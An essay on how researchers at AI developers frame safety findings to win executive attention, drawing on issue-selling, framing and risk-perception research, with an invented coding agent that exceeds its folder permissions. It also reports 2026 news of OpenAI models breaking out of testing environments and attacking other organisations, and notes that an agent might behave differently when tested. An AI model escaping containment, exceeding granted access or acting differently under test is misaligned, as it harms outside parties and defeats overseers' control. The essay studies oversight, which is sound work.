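# How the framing of safety issues affects management attention at AI developers

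## What issue selling and framing are

Issue selling is management researchers' term for efforts by people in an organisation to influence others' attention to an issue and their understanding of it. At an AI developer (a company that trains and releases AI models), the issue may be a safety problem that a researcher or engineer has found. Senior managers' attention counts because these executives, and sometimes directors, can delay a release, assign staff or change a policy. Framing, one part of issue selling, is choosing which features of an issue to present, and in what terms, without changing the facts.

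Take an invented case. A researcher runs a coding agent, an AI model that carries out programming tasks on its own, through 2,000 test tasks. Each task comes with a list of folders the agent may open. In 1,988 runs the agent keeps to the list. In 12 it opens something else, and in one of those 12 the something else is a folder of customer records. Nothing leaks. The release is three weeks away and the researcher has ten minutes with the executive in charge of it. She could open in any of these ways:

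- "The agent stayed within its permissions in 99.4% of runs."
- "The agent went outside its permissions in 0.6% of runs, 12 times in all."
- "The agent opened a folder of customer records without permission, and in three weeks it will be working inside our customers' systems."

All of these are true and come from the same log. An executive who hears only the 99.4% figure might reasonably take it as good news and move on.

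### Why attention is scarce

Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford's *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993) defines issue selling as the process by which individuals affect others' attention to, and understanding of, events, developments and trends that matter for the organisation's performance. A seller can succeed in influencing either attention or understanding and fail with the other. For example, the executive may hear about the 12 runs and remember them, but believe that they come from a badly configured test.

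Dutton and Ashford treat top managers' time and attention as a scarce resource because there are few top managers and many things they could think about. Time they spend on the permissions log can't go to hiring, a lawsuit or the launch. They also can't follow every development personally, so they depend on people further down to keep them informed, and those people's claims about what matters partly determine which issues end up mattering. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and Organizations*, trace the underlying idea to the economist Herbert Simon, who in 1947 described directing managers' attention as a key function of organisations and attributed much of the limit on rational decision-making to an attentional bottleneck.

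A safety issue can therefore fail without anyone opposing it. The researcher who raises it is probably competing mainly with everything else the executive has to deal with that week.

### The attention-based view of the firm

Scarcity doesn't explain which issues get through. Ocasio (1997), in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, proposed an answer that puts most of the weight on the organisation and fairly little on the personality of the manager. He argued that a firm's behaviour results from how the firm channels and distributes its decision-makers' attention, and he built this on three principles:

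- Decision-makers attend to a limited set of issues at any one time, and what they do depends on which ones.
- Which issues they attend to depends on the situation they are in.
- The firm's rules, resources and social relationships determine who ends up in which situation, with which issues in front of them.

Ocasio uses "situation" to refer to what he calls channels, such as meetings, reports, budget requests, personnel reviews and informal conversations. Each channel has a place, a length and a procedure, all of which affect what comes to mind. He gives the example of a committee meeting. Holding it in a manufacturing plant makes production problems more salient, and changing its agenda or duration changes the time available for each issue. On this view, our researcher could take the same log to the same executive and get quite different results in a launch meeting with forty agenda items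 than in a security review devoted to permission violations.

What Ocasio calls attention structures underlie these channels. They include the firm's resources, formal positions and influential people, as well as the "rules of the game", the mostly unwritten assumptions about what counts as success. He illustrates the rules with Microsoft in the 1990s. Bill Gates held that the company's great challenge was to carry its success from one dominant technology to the next, with IBM's early misjudgement of the personal computer as the warning. Under that rule, Microsoft put much of its strategic effort into Internet projects once Netscape appeared. By the same logic, managers at an AI developer whose working rule is to release before competitors would tend to weigh a permissions problem by its effect on the release date. This is an extrapolation, as Ocasio wrote about firms in general.

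He also distinguishes the people who take part in a decision from those who influence it. For example, a board's compensation committee decides on pay, but the chief executive may influence the decision without being in the room. Similarly, the person listening to the researcher may not be the one whose view decides the outcome.

Ocasio described his model as a set of constructs and mechanisms, short of a full theory. His most direct evidence for the effect of situations comes from field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and collaborators. People in parks and parking garages littered less in clean surroundings, and less still when a single piece of litter lay there, which Ocasio takes to mean that the one item drew their attention to the norm. This is decent evidence that situations direct attention, but the setting is very different from that of an executive working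 toward a release date. Later work is closer to that setting. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm*, count among the established findings that the attention of chief executives and top teams affects strategic adaptation and technological innovation, and that formal structure and communication channels together shape strategic agendas. These findings concern where attention goes and what effects it has, but do not show how much a seller gains by choosing better words.

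### Two kinds of framing

Most of the careful evidence on how wording affects people comes from research on political opinion. In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) found that scholars used "frame" in conflicting ways and separated the meanings. A frame in communication is the set of words, images and emphases that a speaker chooses. A frame in thought is what the listener sees as relevant. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame changes the listener's. A researcher who raises a safety issue with an executive controls only the frame in communication, and the executive may well already be thinking about a product launch.

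Druckman then distinguishes equivalency framing from emphasis framing.

Equivalency framing puts the same information in different but logically equivalent words. In a famous demonstration, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people without intervention. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another group saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, only 22% took the certain option.

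The researcher's choice between 99.4% and 0.6% is simpler because it involves no gamble, only one quantity described in positive or negative terms. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman tested this type of wording in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, using a January 2020 survey of 3,510 US adults. Some respondents read that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate emergency care, while others read that 20% live too far away. Parallel versions dealt with school completion, drinking water and contaminated fish. Across the four topics, the negative wording raised average anger from 3.06 to 3.73 on a seven-point scale and perceived seriousness from 4.26 to 4.74. Other respondents read about the problem together with a policy to reduce it, again in positive or negative terms, and the wording made no detectable difference to support for the policy on any of the four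 topics.

These respondents were members of the public, and there is reason to expect smaller effects on an executive. Earlier studies that Sahn and colleagues review found weaker effects among people who already knew the subject or held strong views on it. They also found that the effect grows with the gap between the two numbers, but only until the figure is so extreme that both versions give the same impression. A split of 99.4 to 0.6 may be past that point.

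Psychologists also disagree about why wording affects judgement. Many treat the effect as a bias, in which negative words arouse negative thoughts and these influence the judgement. On the "information leakage" account, the listener's response is fairly sensible, because speakers tend to describe good performance in positive terms and bad performance in negative ones. Someone who hears "0.6% of runs went outside permissions" therefore infers that 0.6% is worse than normal. If this account is right, an executive who reacts to the wording is partly reacting to the researcher's judgement of the log, which is useful if the researcher knows what rate is normal and misleading if not.

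The other kind, emphasis framing, is more common in research. Sahn and colleagues cite a count in which only 10% of 372 political framing experiments used equivalency framing. In emphasis framing, the speaker stresses some relevant considerations over others, and the alternative versions are not logically equivalent. In one of Druckman's examples, people judge a Ku Klux Klan rally differently depending on whether the speaker presents it as a matter of free speech or of public safety. In another, people tend to support more government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps poor people get ahead, and to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. The opening line about customer records is emphasis framing. So are business framing, which presents an issue by its effect on revenue, cost, legal exposure, reputation or product quality, and moral framing, which presents it as a matter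 of duty or of harm to others.

Changing the emphasis gives the executive a new reason to act, which changing only the wording does not, but it usually pushes something else into the background. A researcher who talks only about the customer folder and never mentions that the incident happened once in 2,000 runs leaves a wrong impression without saying anything false.

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020), a combined analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. These results may not apply to managers, since approving a release delay is unlike voting. But the pattern matches the survey result on remedies, and it's a reason to doubt that an executive's visible concern predicts much about what the executive will do.

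### From noticing to carrying out

Attention, in the sense of time spent considering an issue, is therefore worth keeping apart from action, meaning a change in a decision, budget, rule or product. Ocasio's own definition of attention is broad and takes in noticing, interpreting and the focusing of effort. He also separates the options managers consider from the resources needed to act on them, and points out that firms don't always implement what they decide. Put in order, these ideas give a rough sequence for the permissions case:

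1. Noticing. The executive learns that the agent left its permitted folders. The issue stalls here if the result stays in a test dashboard, or sits on page nine of a report.
2. Interpreting. The executive forms a view of what the 12 runs are: a test error, an ordinary bug, or a sign that the agent will do this to customers. Once people file it as an ordinary bug, it joins a queue of several hundred others.
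3. Deciding. Someone picks a response, such as a delay, a tighter sandbox, extra monitoring or acceptance of the risk. This often stalls because nobody has brought an option the executive could say yes to.
4. Funding. The response needs engineers, computing time or days in the schedule. An executive can agree wholeheartedly and assign no one.
5. Carrying out. Engineers make the change, test it and keep it in place. Ocasio's example is a strategic plan: an executive committee adopts it in one move, and implementation then takes a myriad of further moves by other people.

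Real cases are less orderly than this. An engineer may fix the problem before any executive hears of it, or another team may undo a decision by restoring the old permissions to meet its own deadline. Framing matters most obviously in the steps up to the decision. After that, much more depends on who is responsible for the work and whether anyone checks it.

### Who the senior managers are, and how staff reach them

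Senior managers at an AI developer typically include the chief executive, the heads of research, product and security, the chief lawyer and, for the largest decisions, the board or one of its committees. Titles and powers differ between companies, so this is a general sketch. Safety researchers tend to reach these people through test results that feed into a release review, where managers decide whether a model is ready. Security staff have incident procedures, usually with severity levels and rules about whom to call. Product staff meet executives in planning meetings, often more regularly than the other two groups do, and with the launch date already on the agenda. Staff can also reach an executive informally, by sending a direct message or talking to someone the executive trusts.

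The researcher could report the 12 runs through any of these channels, as a safety finding, a security incident or a product defect. Each label comes with its own forms, audience and sense of urgency, so the researcher partly frames the issue by choosing a channel.

### What kinds of evidence there are

No published experiment seems to have varied the framing of a safety issue inside a frontier AI developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models. The available evidence is indirect, and it varies a lot in how well it can show whether framing changed what managers did.

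Experiments provide the strongest evidence on whether wording itself changes people's reactions. Sahn and colleagues assigned the wording at random, so the difference in anger between the groups is very likely due to the wording. But such results may not apply to managers at AI developers, because most participants are members of the public or students who answer once, about an issue they aren't responsible for, with no budget at stake.

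Field studies in other industries deal with real managers and real issues. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* summarises a study, published in August 2001, in which researchers asked 42 midlevel managers at a non-profit hospital to describe incidents in which they had tried to direct top managers' attention to an issue. Accounts like these show which tactics people use and which ones they associate with success. They can't establish that a tactic caused the success, because people misremember, and any tactic can look effective if the issue would have succeeded anyway.

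Interviews in technology companies have the same weakness and are usually harder to check, because staff speak in confidence about decisions that outsiders can't see. I rank these interviews third for that reason. But the companies are much more like AI developers, with similar release schedules and arguments about risk, so the interviews are the better guide to which framings staff use and what they fear will happen if they choose badly.

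Press accounts and company post-mortems (a company's own reports on what went wrong) are the weakest of these sources for showing that framing caused an outcome, because each covers a single case that nobody can rerun with a different memo. Journalists depend on sources who may have a grievance or a reputation to protect, and a company chooses what to publish about itself. But these documents are often the only evidence available on frontier AI developers. They can also cover whether the release date changed, who got the staff, and whether the fix was still in place months later, which are late steps that survey experiments almost never reach.

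## Finding out who decides, when, and whether persuasion can work

The researcher with the permissions log has ten minutes with one executive, three weeks before the release. Before choosing among her three opening lines, she needs to know whether that executive can still change anything, whether someone else has to agree, and what she risks by asking. If the executive settled the matter last month, or never had the power to settle it, her choice of opening line will make little difference.

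### Who holds the decision, and when it is open

The fullest account of this from inside technology companies is *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which is based on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former "responsible AI" staff at technology and consulting firms. These staff try to get product teams to fix problems such as a model that performs worse for some groups of people.

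The interviewees tended to say that power lay with product managers, who bring together the people, money and time a product needs. When nobody had budgeted for relabelling a flawed dataset, ethics workers sometimes had to persuade the product team to pay for it. But the interviewees said that company leaders set the launch dates, with investors' expectations in mind. So the permissions problem might well have two owners, a product manager who can assign an engineer to tighten the sandbox (the sealed-off environment the agent runs in) and someone more senior who can move the launch date. The ten minutes are wasted if the request goes to the one who can't grant it.

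Timing matters for a similar reason. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when a product team consulted them at the design stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. More often, the team came to them after training the model and shortly before deploying it, and everyone had to rush. One interviewee thought that most of the anger at late suggestions would disappear if ethics staff were involved very early.

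That advice is harder to follow in frontier safety work, since many findings, including the 12 runs, don't exist until there is a trained model to test. But the researcher could have agreed with the executive months earlier on a result that would hold up the release, such as any unauthorised access to customer data. The executive would then have considered the question before the launch date was close. This is an inference from the interviews, and Ali and colleagues did not test it.

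A few interviewees worked at companies with a formal early review, but most described no such process. At those few companies, product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment marked as a "sensitive use". Under this process, someone looks at an issue even if nobody is good at persuading others that it matters.

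Knowledge of who decides also goes out of date, because a reorganisation can remove the person who had agreed to listen. Interviewees complained of constant reorganisations, and one had three different bosses during a three-month internship.

### What it costs to ask

*Reading the wind* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 1997) reports two studies of what middle managers consider when deciding whether to raise a strategic issue with top management. In the first, the signs of a favourable context that managers named most often were top managers' willingness to listen and a supportive culture. They took fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty as signs that they should keep quiet.

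The second study examined "image risk", roughly the risk that raising an issue will make others think less of the person who raises it. Managers associated this risk mainly with breaking the organisation's norms about how to raise issues, raising them in a politically vulnerable way, and having a distant relationship with top management. Many safety researchers probably have such a distant relationship, as they may see the relevant executive for ten minutes every few months.

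Both studies record what managers believe about their surroundings, and those beliefs may be wrong. A manager who wrongly concludes that the boss won't listen stays silent and never finds out. The cues can also be quite indirect. In *Red light, green light*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2002) studied women managers who were deciding whether to raise gender-equity issues. The women mentioned cues such as the organisation's demographic make-up, how exclusive its culture seemed, and the qualities of top managers.

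Even a successful attempt to raise an issue can harm the person who makes it. Psych Safety's *Selling Issues to Top Management*, an online summary of Dutton and Ashford's 1993 paper of that name, lists two measures of success, top managers' attention and the seller's credibility, and notes that they often conflict. For example, telling top managers that an issue is their responsibility should get more of their attention but puts the seller's credibility at risk. Raising an issue in public should also get attention, and makes a change in credibility more likely, for better or worse. Bringing colleagues along should raise attention while making such a change less likely. Dutton and Ashford offered these as propositions for others to test, so they are best read as informed guesses. In their account, the worst outcomes for a seller include being sidelined, demoted or fired.

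Ali and colleagues' interviewees described the risks of raising concerns from experience. One said that being "very loud" about slowing a product down was risky because nothing in the process provided for it. Another had started his company's AI ethics work and then left. He expected to be the one who spotted a serious problem near a launch, and he saw no protection for himself if he reported it. Interviewees also said that these risks were greater for people from marginalised groups. Many of the more than 150 people the researchers contacted declined to take part, some because of non-disclosure agreements or their employers' legal advice, so the staff most at risk may be missing from the sample.

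### What sellers do

The best-known field evidence on tactics is the hospital study mentioned earlier, *Moves that matter* (Dutton, Ashford and colleagues, 2001). The 42 managers gave 82 accounts of successful and failed attempts to get an issue noticed. MIT Sloan Management Review describes three groups of "moves" in these accounts.

- Packaging. Managers presented the issue with the logic of a business plan, or tied it to other issues and goals.
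- Involvement. They brought in peers and superiors, sometimes through a formal group and sometimes informally.
- Process. They used formal channels, did their homework before speaking, and thought about timing, including when to persist and when to bring in other people.

For the permissions log, packaging might mean linking the 12 runs to a security commitment the company has made to customers. Involvement might mean getting the head of security to look at the log first. The process moves would include repeating the 12 runs before telling anyone, since an executive will probably first ask whether the test was broken. The next step would be to decide whether to raise the result at the release review or in a private message.

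Dutton and colleagues described their data as managers' "implicit theories" of what works. They also concluded that knowledge of the organisation is critical to carrying out the moves. That helps explain why a formal memo can be the normal way to raise a problem at one company and look like an accusation at another.

The accounts are recollections, so they can't show how much any of these moves raises the chance of success, and they all come from one organisation. The managers also had more standing than many safety researchers, who may have no staff or budget of their own.

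### How managers receive a suggestion

Experiments avoid relying on people's memories of past events. In *Effects of message, source, and context*, Whiting and colleagues (2012) ran three laboratory studies of how people rate the performance of an employee who speaks up. They varied the speaker (expertise and trustworthiness), the message (whether it offered a solution and whether it was positive or negative) and the context (when the employee spoke and whether the organisation's norms favoured speaking up). At least one factor in each group affected the ratings. Most of the effects were indirect, operating through how much the raters liked the employee, whether they thought the employee wanted to help others, and whether the comment seemed constructive.

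These experiments measured how people judged the speaker, so they are decent evidence that the way someone raises an issue affects how much it hurts their standing, but much weaker evidence that it affects what a company does.

Other work suggests that who raises an issue matters a good deal. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, reports in a research summary that managers tend to respond better to employees with more expertise, credibility or status, and to a respectful, friendly and humble tone. In a field study of 55 leaders and 214 employees, MacMillan et al. (2019) found that leaders' interest in messages about threats depended partly on who sent them. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) found that managers who were less confident in their own ability to manage were also less receptive to employees' ideas. A researcher can't do much about a manager's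 confidence, except perhaps avoid presenting the log as proof that the executive missed something.

She may also not need to deliver the message herself. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed over two million reports that employees made through internal reporting systems at publicly traded US companies. Managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. This surprising result may not carry over to technical findings, where the executive will want to question whoever ran the test. But it's some reason to think a trusted colleague could pass the log on without weakening the case.

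### Agreement without action

Ali and colleagues' interviews suggest that a manager can see a problem, agree that it matters and still do nothing. Most of these tactics, however, assume that the main difficulty is getting managers to see the problem. The ethics workers they interviewed mostly found product teams pleasant and willing to help. One recalled that nobody was hostile, but teams would say they had no time because they had to launch.

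These workers had no authority to require changes, so they relied on relationships. One asked around about whose opinion mattered on a product team, then worked with the team's manager and an engineer to decide who needed to attend when he presented his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics", adopted product teams' jargon, and told them she was there to help them make a better product. Some teams were curious and engaged, while others became defensive, or acknowledged the criticism and said they wouldn't act on it. Ethics workers spent more of their effort on receptive teams and sometimes gave up on the rest, so the teams with the worst problems could easily get the least attention.

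Obstacles higher up in the company were harder to overcome by persuasion. A former engineer and ethics worker said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch, because people at the top had no incentive to. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement said his group had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and a product that increased engagement needed no comparable proof that it was harmless.

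Framing can't help a message that never reaches managers, and some managers had barely heard of the people trying to persuade them. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers from their own networks who worked at large technology firms. Only six replied, which is a tiny sample, and just one of them knew of a responsible AI team at their company.

These interviews mostly concern fairness in ordinary products. A frontier model that breaks into other people's computers could hurt its developer directly and quickly, so executives may have more reason to listen. Events at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that reason isn't always enough.

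### The OpenAI emails

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The New York Times, September 2026) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI's models later broke out of their testing environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

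Employees told The New York Times that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed the concerns or acted too slowly. They also said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved. If that's right, a researcher who went straight to Altman because of his title might have reached the wrong person.

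Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He added that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. In the remarks the Times printed, he did not dispute the emails. The reporters saw messages themselves, so their account is stronger than one based only on memory, but they relied on unnamed employees for what happened next. The Times discloses in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

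The same article describes a warning that OpenAI did act on. Researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, found a flaw that could expose all of a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. They reported it to OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, where it went unaddressed. Patrick Wardle of the foundation then contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded, the report reached the right engineers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw.

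### Executives who seem out of touch

Two months later, the complaint had spread beyond one set of emails. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. These sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Multiple employees of frontier developers said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Mills also reported fear among staff that executives would choose profits over safety.

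An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for a recent model to allow more security work. Such a delay is better evidence of action than a statement of concern, because it changes a decision. But neither reply shows what employees said to executives, or whether it made a difference.

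The two complaints from staff need different remedies. If executives are out of touch, they lack information or have misread it, and a clearer account of the risk could help. If they would choose profits over safety anyway, a clearer account would mostly help them understand the risk they are accepting. Mills also quotes leaders at both companies who publicly endorse limits on AI development or say that it is moving too fast. These leaders have plainly heard the general warning, so rewording it would probably add little, but they may still not know the state of a particular model or test.

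### The objection from incentives and authority

One objection is that framing hardly matters because managers do what their company rewards and their position allows. On this view, the wording of a safety concern mostly affects how they phrase a refusal.

The objection is strong. According to the Times, OpenAI's executives answered the warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule. They didn't say they had failed to see the problem. The product teams in Ali and colleagues' study agreed that the issues mattered and launched anyway, so they didn't lack sympathy. The success stories fit the objection too. Offering to help "make a better product" works because the company already rewards better products, and the ethics worker's skill lay in spotting that existing incentive. A few interviewees had found that a product shouldn't use AI at all, and in that situation the phrase doesn't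 appeal to any incentive the company already has.

A sceptic could add that people's recollections probably exaggerate how much skill mattered, since few will report that they said roughly the same thing as everyone else but happened to say it when the company was doing well.

Some evidence points the other way. In Wardle's case, the flaw was the same before and after he contacted people directly, and the company's incentives had presumably not changed much, but the response depended on whom he reached. However, this supports choosing the right channel more than choosing the right words, and a company gives up far less by fixing a bug than by delaying a model.

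Lauche and Erez (2023), in *The Relational Dynamics of Issue Selling*, followed middle managers trying to start strategic change at six manufacturing companies, and concluded that people without formal power can initiate and shape change. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* covers six years at a high-tech manufacturer, where a group of employees tried to get environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group changed its tactics considerably, partly because it learned from earlier attempts and partly because it gradually built up its own assets.

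The second of these studies partly supports the sceptic, since the group's growing resources evidently mattered. But it also shows that a group's position can change. A seller can use early, modest successes to gain the standing that later requests need. Sellers can also try to change the incentives themselves. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had been advised that it would change everything if they got the chief executive to adopt an ethics measure as a "North Star" metric, a headline figure that guides the company's decisions. Sellers would still need to persuade the chief executive, but about what the company rewards instead of about a single launch.

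The objection looks mostly right about demanding requests made close to a launch, when many safety findings turn up. It looks much weaker for easy fixes and for decisions that nobody has made yet. Six years is a very long time at a frontier AI developer, so the slow route that worked in manufacturing may not be available.

### Telling bad framing from unwillingness

A researcher who gets a refusal usually can't see why, but can narrow down the reason by checking a few things, most of which need only a follow-up conversation.

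| What she checks | Suggests poor framing | Suggests unwillingness |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's own summary of the problem | It leaves out the customer records, or treats the 12 runs as a test error | It is accurate, and the answer is still no |
| The reason for refusing | "This doesn't look serious" | "We can't move the date" |
| A second attempt with the same facts but a different messenger, meeting or emphasis | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |
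| A version of the request that costs almost nothing | It also goes nowhere, because the problem hasn't registered | It goes through quickly, while a delay stays off the table |
| What result would change the executive's mind | The executive names one | The executive can't name one, or raises the bar once she meets it |

No single row is conclusive. An executive who privately thinks the 12 runs are trivial may still blame the schedule because that is more polite. A different messenger may also succeed because of their status, which would be stronger evidence for the sceptic's view of authority than for the value of better wording.

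Frustrated sellers tend to overlook a third possibility, which is that the executive understands the finding, cares about it, and judges the risk small enough to accept. In that case the two disagree about the evidence, and the useful response is to find out which fact they disagree on and run the test that would settle it. The last row of the table helps here, because an executive who disagrees in good faith should be able to say what would count as a reason to delay.

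Another sign is how a company responds when circumstances change but the argument stays the same. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and, as The New York Times reports, said that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its researchers had raised. Months earlier, employees' warnings about testing had produced no change. Public incidents had since made inaction more damaging to the company, but they had also given executives new information, since a model that has actually escaped is much stronger evidence than a worry that one might. Because both changed at once, the reversal doesn't show whether the company had previously been unwilling to act or just unconvinced.

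For the original emails, unwillingness seems the more likely explanation. The executives responded about the schedule, and employees say they raised such concerns repeatedly over months, so they had several chances to find better words. However, the Times does not print the emails in full. If the emails mentioned only inadequate monitoring, and not what an unmonitored model might do or how many days extra monitoring would add, then the executives were weighing a vague worry against a definite date, and better framing might have helped.

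## Stating the size of a risk

An executive can't weigh "we aren't monitoring this properly" against a release date without knowing roughly how big the problem is. A researcher can describe its size in at least four ways, and each can mislead, even when accurate, if she leaves out the others.

- Frequency is how often something happens. It needs a denominator, such as runs, customers or days, and a small one such as a single run makes almost any event sound rare.
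- Severity is how bad one event is. If the researcher leaves it out, the executive will probably assume something like the last bug they dealt with.
- Exposure is the number of people or systems that an event could reach. It can grow a hundredfold after launch while the frequency per run stays the same.
- Uncertainty is how far off the other figures might be. An estimate without it sounds firmer than it is, but a researcher who talks about little else may sound as if she has found nothing.

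### Three events in 40,000 runs

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose engineers fix the main cause of the 12 permission violations. The researcher then runs a larger test, and the agent takes three unauthorised actions in 40,000 runs. The company expects customers to start 2 million runs a day.

Three unauthorised actions in 40,000 runs is a rate of 0.0075%, or about one run in 13,000. At 2 million runs a day, that would be 150 unauthorised actions a day. The researcher could use any of these three figures in her memo.

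An executive who reads that "unauthorised actions are very rare" has to guess how often they happen. One reader might take it to mean once a year and another once in 1,000 runs, which at two million runs a day would be 2,000 unauthorised actions daily.

"The agent takes unauthorised actions in 0.0075% of runs" is precise, and it's the right figure for comparing two versions of the agent. But to work out how many incidents to expect, an executive has to know the expected number of runs and multiply, which few people will do in a ten-minute meeting.

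Telling managers "We expect about 150 unauthorised actions a day" saves them the multiplication and leads naturally to practical questions, such as who will deal with the actions and how many will involve customer records. But the figure would sound just as alarming if all 150 were trivial, so it needs to be accompanied by their severity and the daily total of 2 million actions.

The figure of 150 is also much less certain than it looks, because it is based on only three events. Under the Poisson model, which is standard for counts of rare, independent events, the 95% interval for an observed count of three is about 0.62 to 8.77. If she repeated the test many times and computed an interval this way each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. Daily use is 50 times the size of the test, so the interval for daily events is roughly 31 to 438.

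If the true rate of unauthorised actions is p, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p) to the power n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 40,000 runs, 3/n is 0.0075%, so even if the test had found none, there could still be up to about 150 unauthorised actions a day. But an executive who hears "we ran it 40,000 times and saw none" will probably conclude that it doesn't happen.

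All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, which may be false. Testers often pick difficult tasks, which would make the estimate too high, while customers may have messier permissions than the test environment, which would make it too low. The agent might also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. If real tasks trigger the problem ten times as often as test tasks, the estimate becomes 1,500 a day, far outside the interval, which accounts only for sampling error. The memo should state this assumption next to the number, since the executive may know more than the researcher about how customers will use the product.

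### Why bigger numbers don't bring proportionate concern

Converting a rate into a daily count produces a larger number, but people's concern usually grows much more slowly than the number does. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues tested a version they call psychophysical numbing.

In their first study, 54 undergraduates imagined that they were officials of a small developing country choosing which programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would provide clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera, and each would save 4,500 lives. One served a camp of 11,000 people and the other a camp of 250,000. The students rated each against a transport programme and an employment programme, but not against each other, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive numbers favoured the refugees. The programme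 for the smaller camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the larger camp averaged −0.20.

Most students understood that both programmes would save the same number of people, but when asked directly, about 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger. Some reasons for preferring the smaller camp could be sensible, for example a lower risk of riots or reinfection, but only one student mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to help the larger camp. A second study, with 162 students and a more detailed scenario, also found that people judged the same life-saving aid more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk.

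Jenni and Loewenstein found something similar in two studies of why people will spend more to save identified victims than statistical ones. The most important cause was that identified victims usually make up a high proportion of those at risk. So the same fix may well seem more worthwhile if a researcher reports that it prevents 140 of 150 unauthorised actions a day than if they report that it prevents 140 of 20,000 permission errors.

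The choice of time unit may matter too. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. Perceived size grew as the number of deaths raised to the power 0.32, so a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large (the paper gives about three times, which would need an exponent near 0.5). When the researchers presented the same death tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, making perceived size almost proportional to the number of deaths. This somewhat supports writing "about 150 a day" instead of an annual total of about 55,000, although judging wars is very different from reviewing a software release.

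Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, explains numbing through affect, the quick and often unconscious sense that something is good or bad. He argues that people need this feeling to give information meaning, and that statistics about large losses of life produce very little of it. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, a review of related work, describes evidence that as the number of victims rises, compassion can level off and sometimes falls. Researchers often respond by telling the story of a single victim, though this approach has its own problems.

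Another explanation relies much more on comparison than on emotion. An article from the British Academy describes a model in which people judge a death toll against others they have come across. Most fatal events kill few people, so people notice differences between small tolls more than differences between large ones. The model also predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock people more in a country unused to mass deaths. If executives judge problems in the same way, 150 a day will seem enormous to someone who oversees payments and unremarkable to someone who reads crash reports for a product with millions of users. The researcher could find out which figures the executive sees every week before deciding which ones to put next to her own.

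These experiments are good evidence that people can read an accurate number and still not grasp how large a risk is, but they are weak evidence about how much any particular wording would change a release decision.

### Size competes with novelty and fit

The size of an issue only partly determines whether it gets noticed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *How to win the attention of top executives*, surveyed 81 pairs of managers at Chinese companies. In each pair, a subsidiary manager had recently proposed an issue to headquarters and rated how much attention it received. A top executive at headquarters rated how much the issue would benefit the organisation, how well it fitted the company's values and practices (which the researchers call legitimacy), and how new it was.

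Executives' attention rose with the expected benefits. As legitimacy or novelty increased, attention first rose and then fell. Executives apparently overlooked both entirely familiar issues and issues so new that they were hard to understand.

Outside threats changed this pattern. When executives felt that the company was likely to lose resources, such as market share, their attention to very novel issues fell off less. When they felt that they were losing control, for example because of new regulation, their attention to highly legitimate issues fell off less. The researchers attribute this to people taking more risks when they expect a loss anyway, and relying on what they know when they feel controlled from outside.

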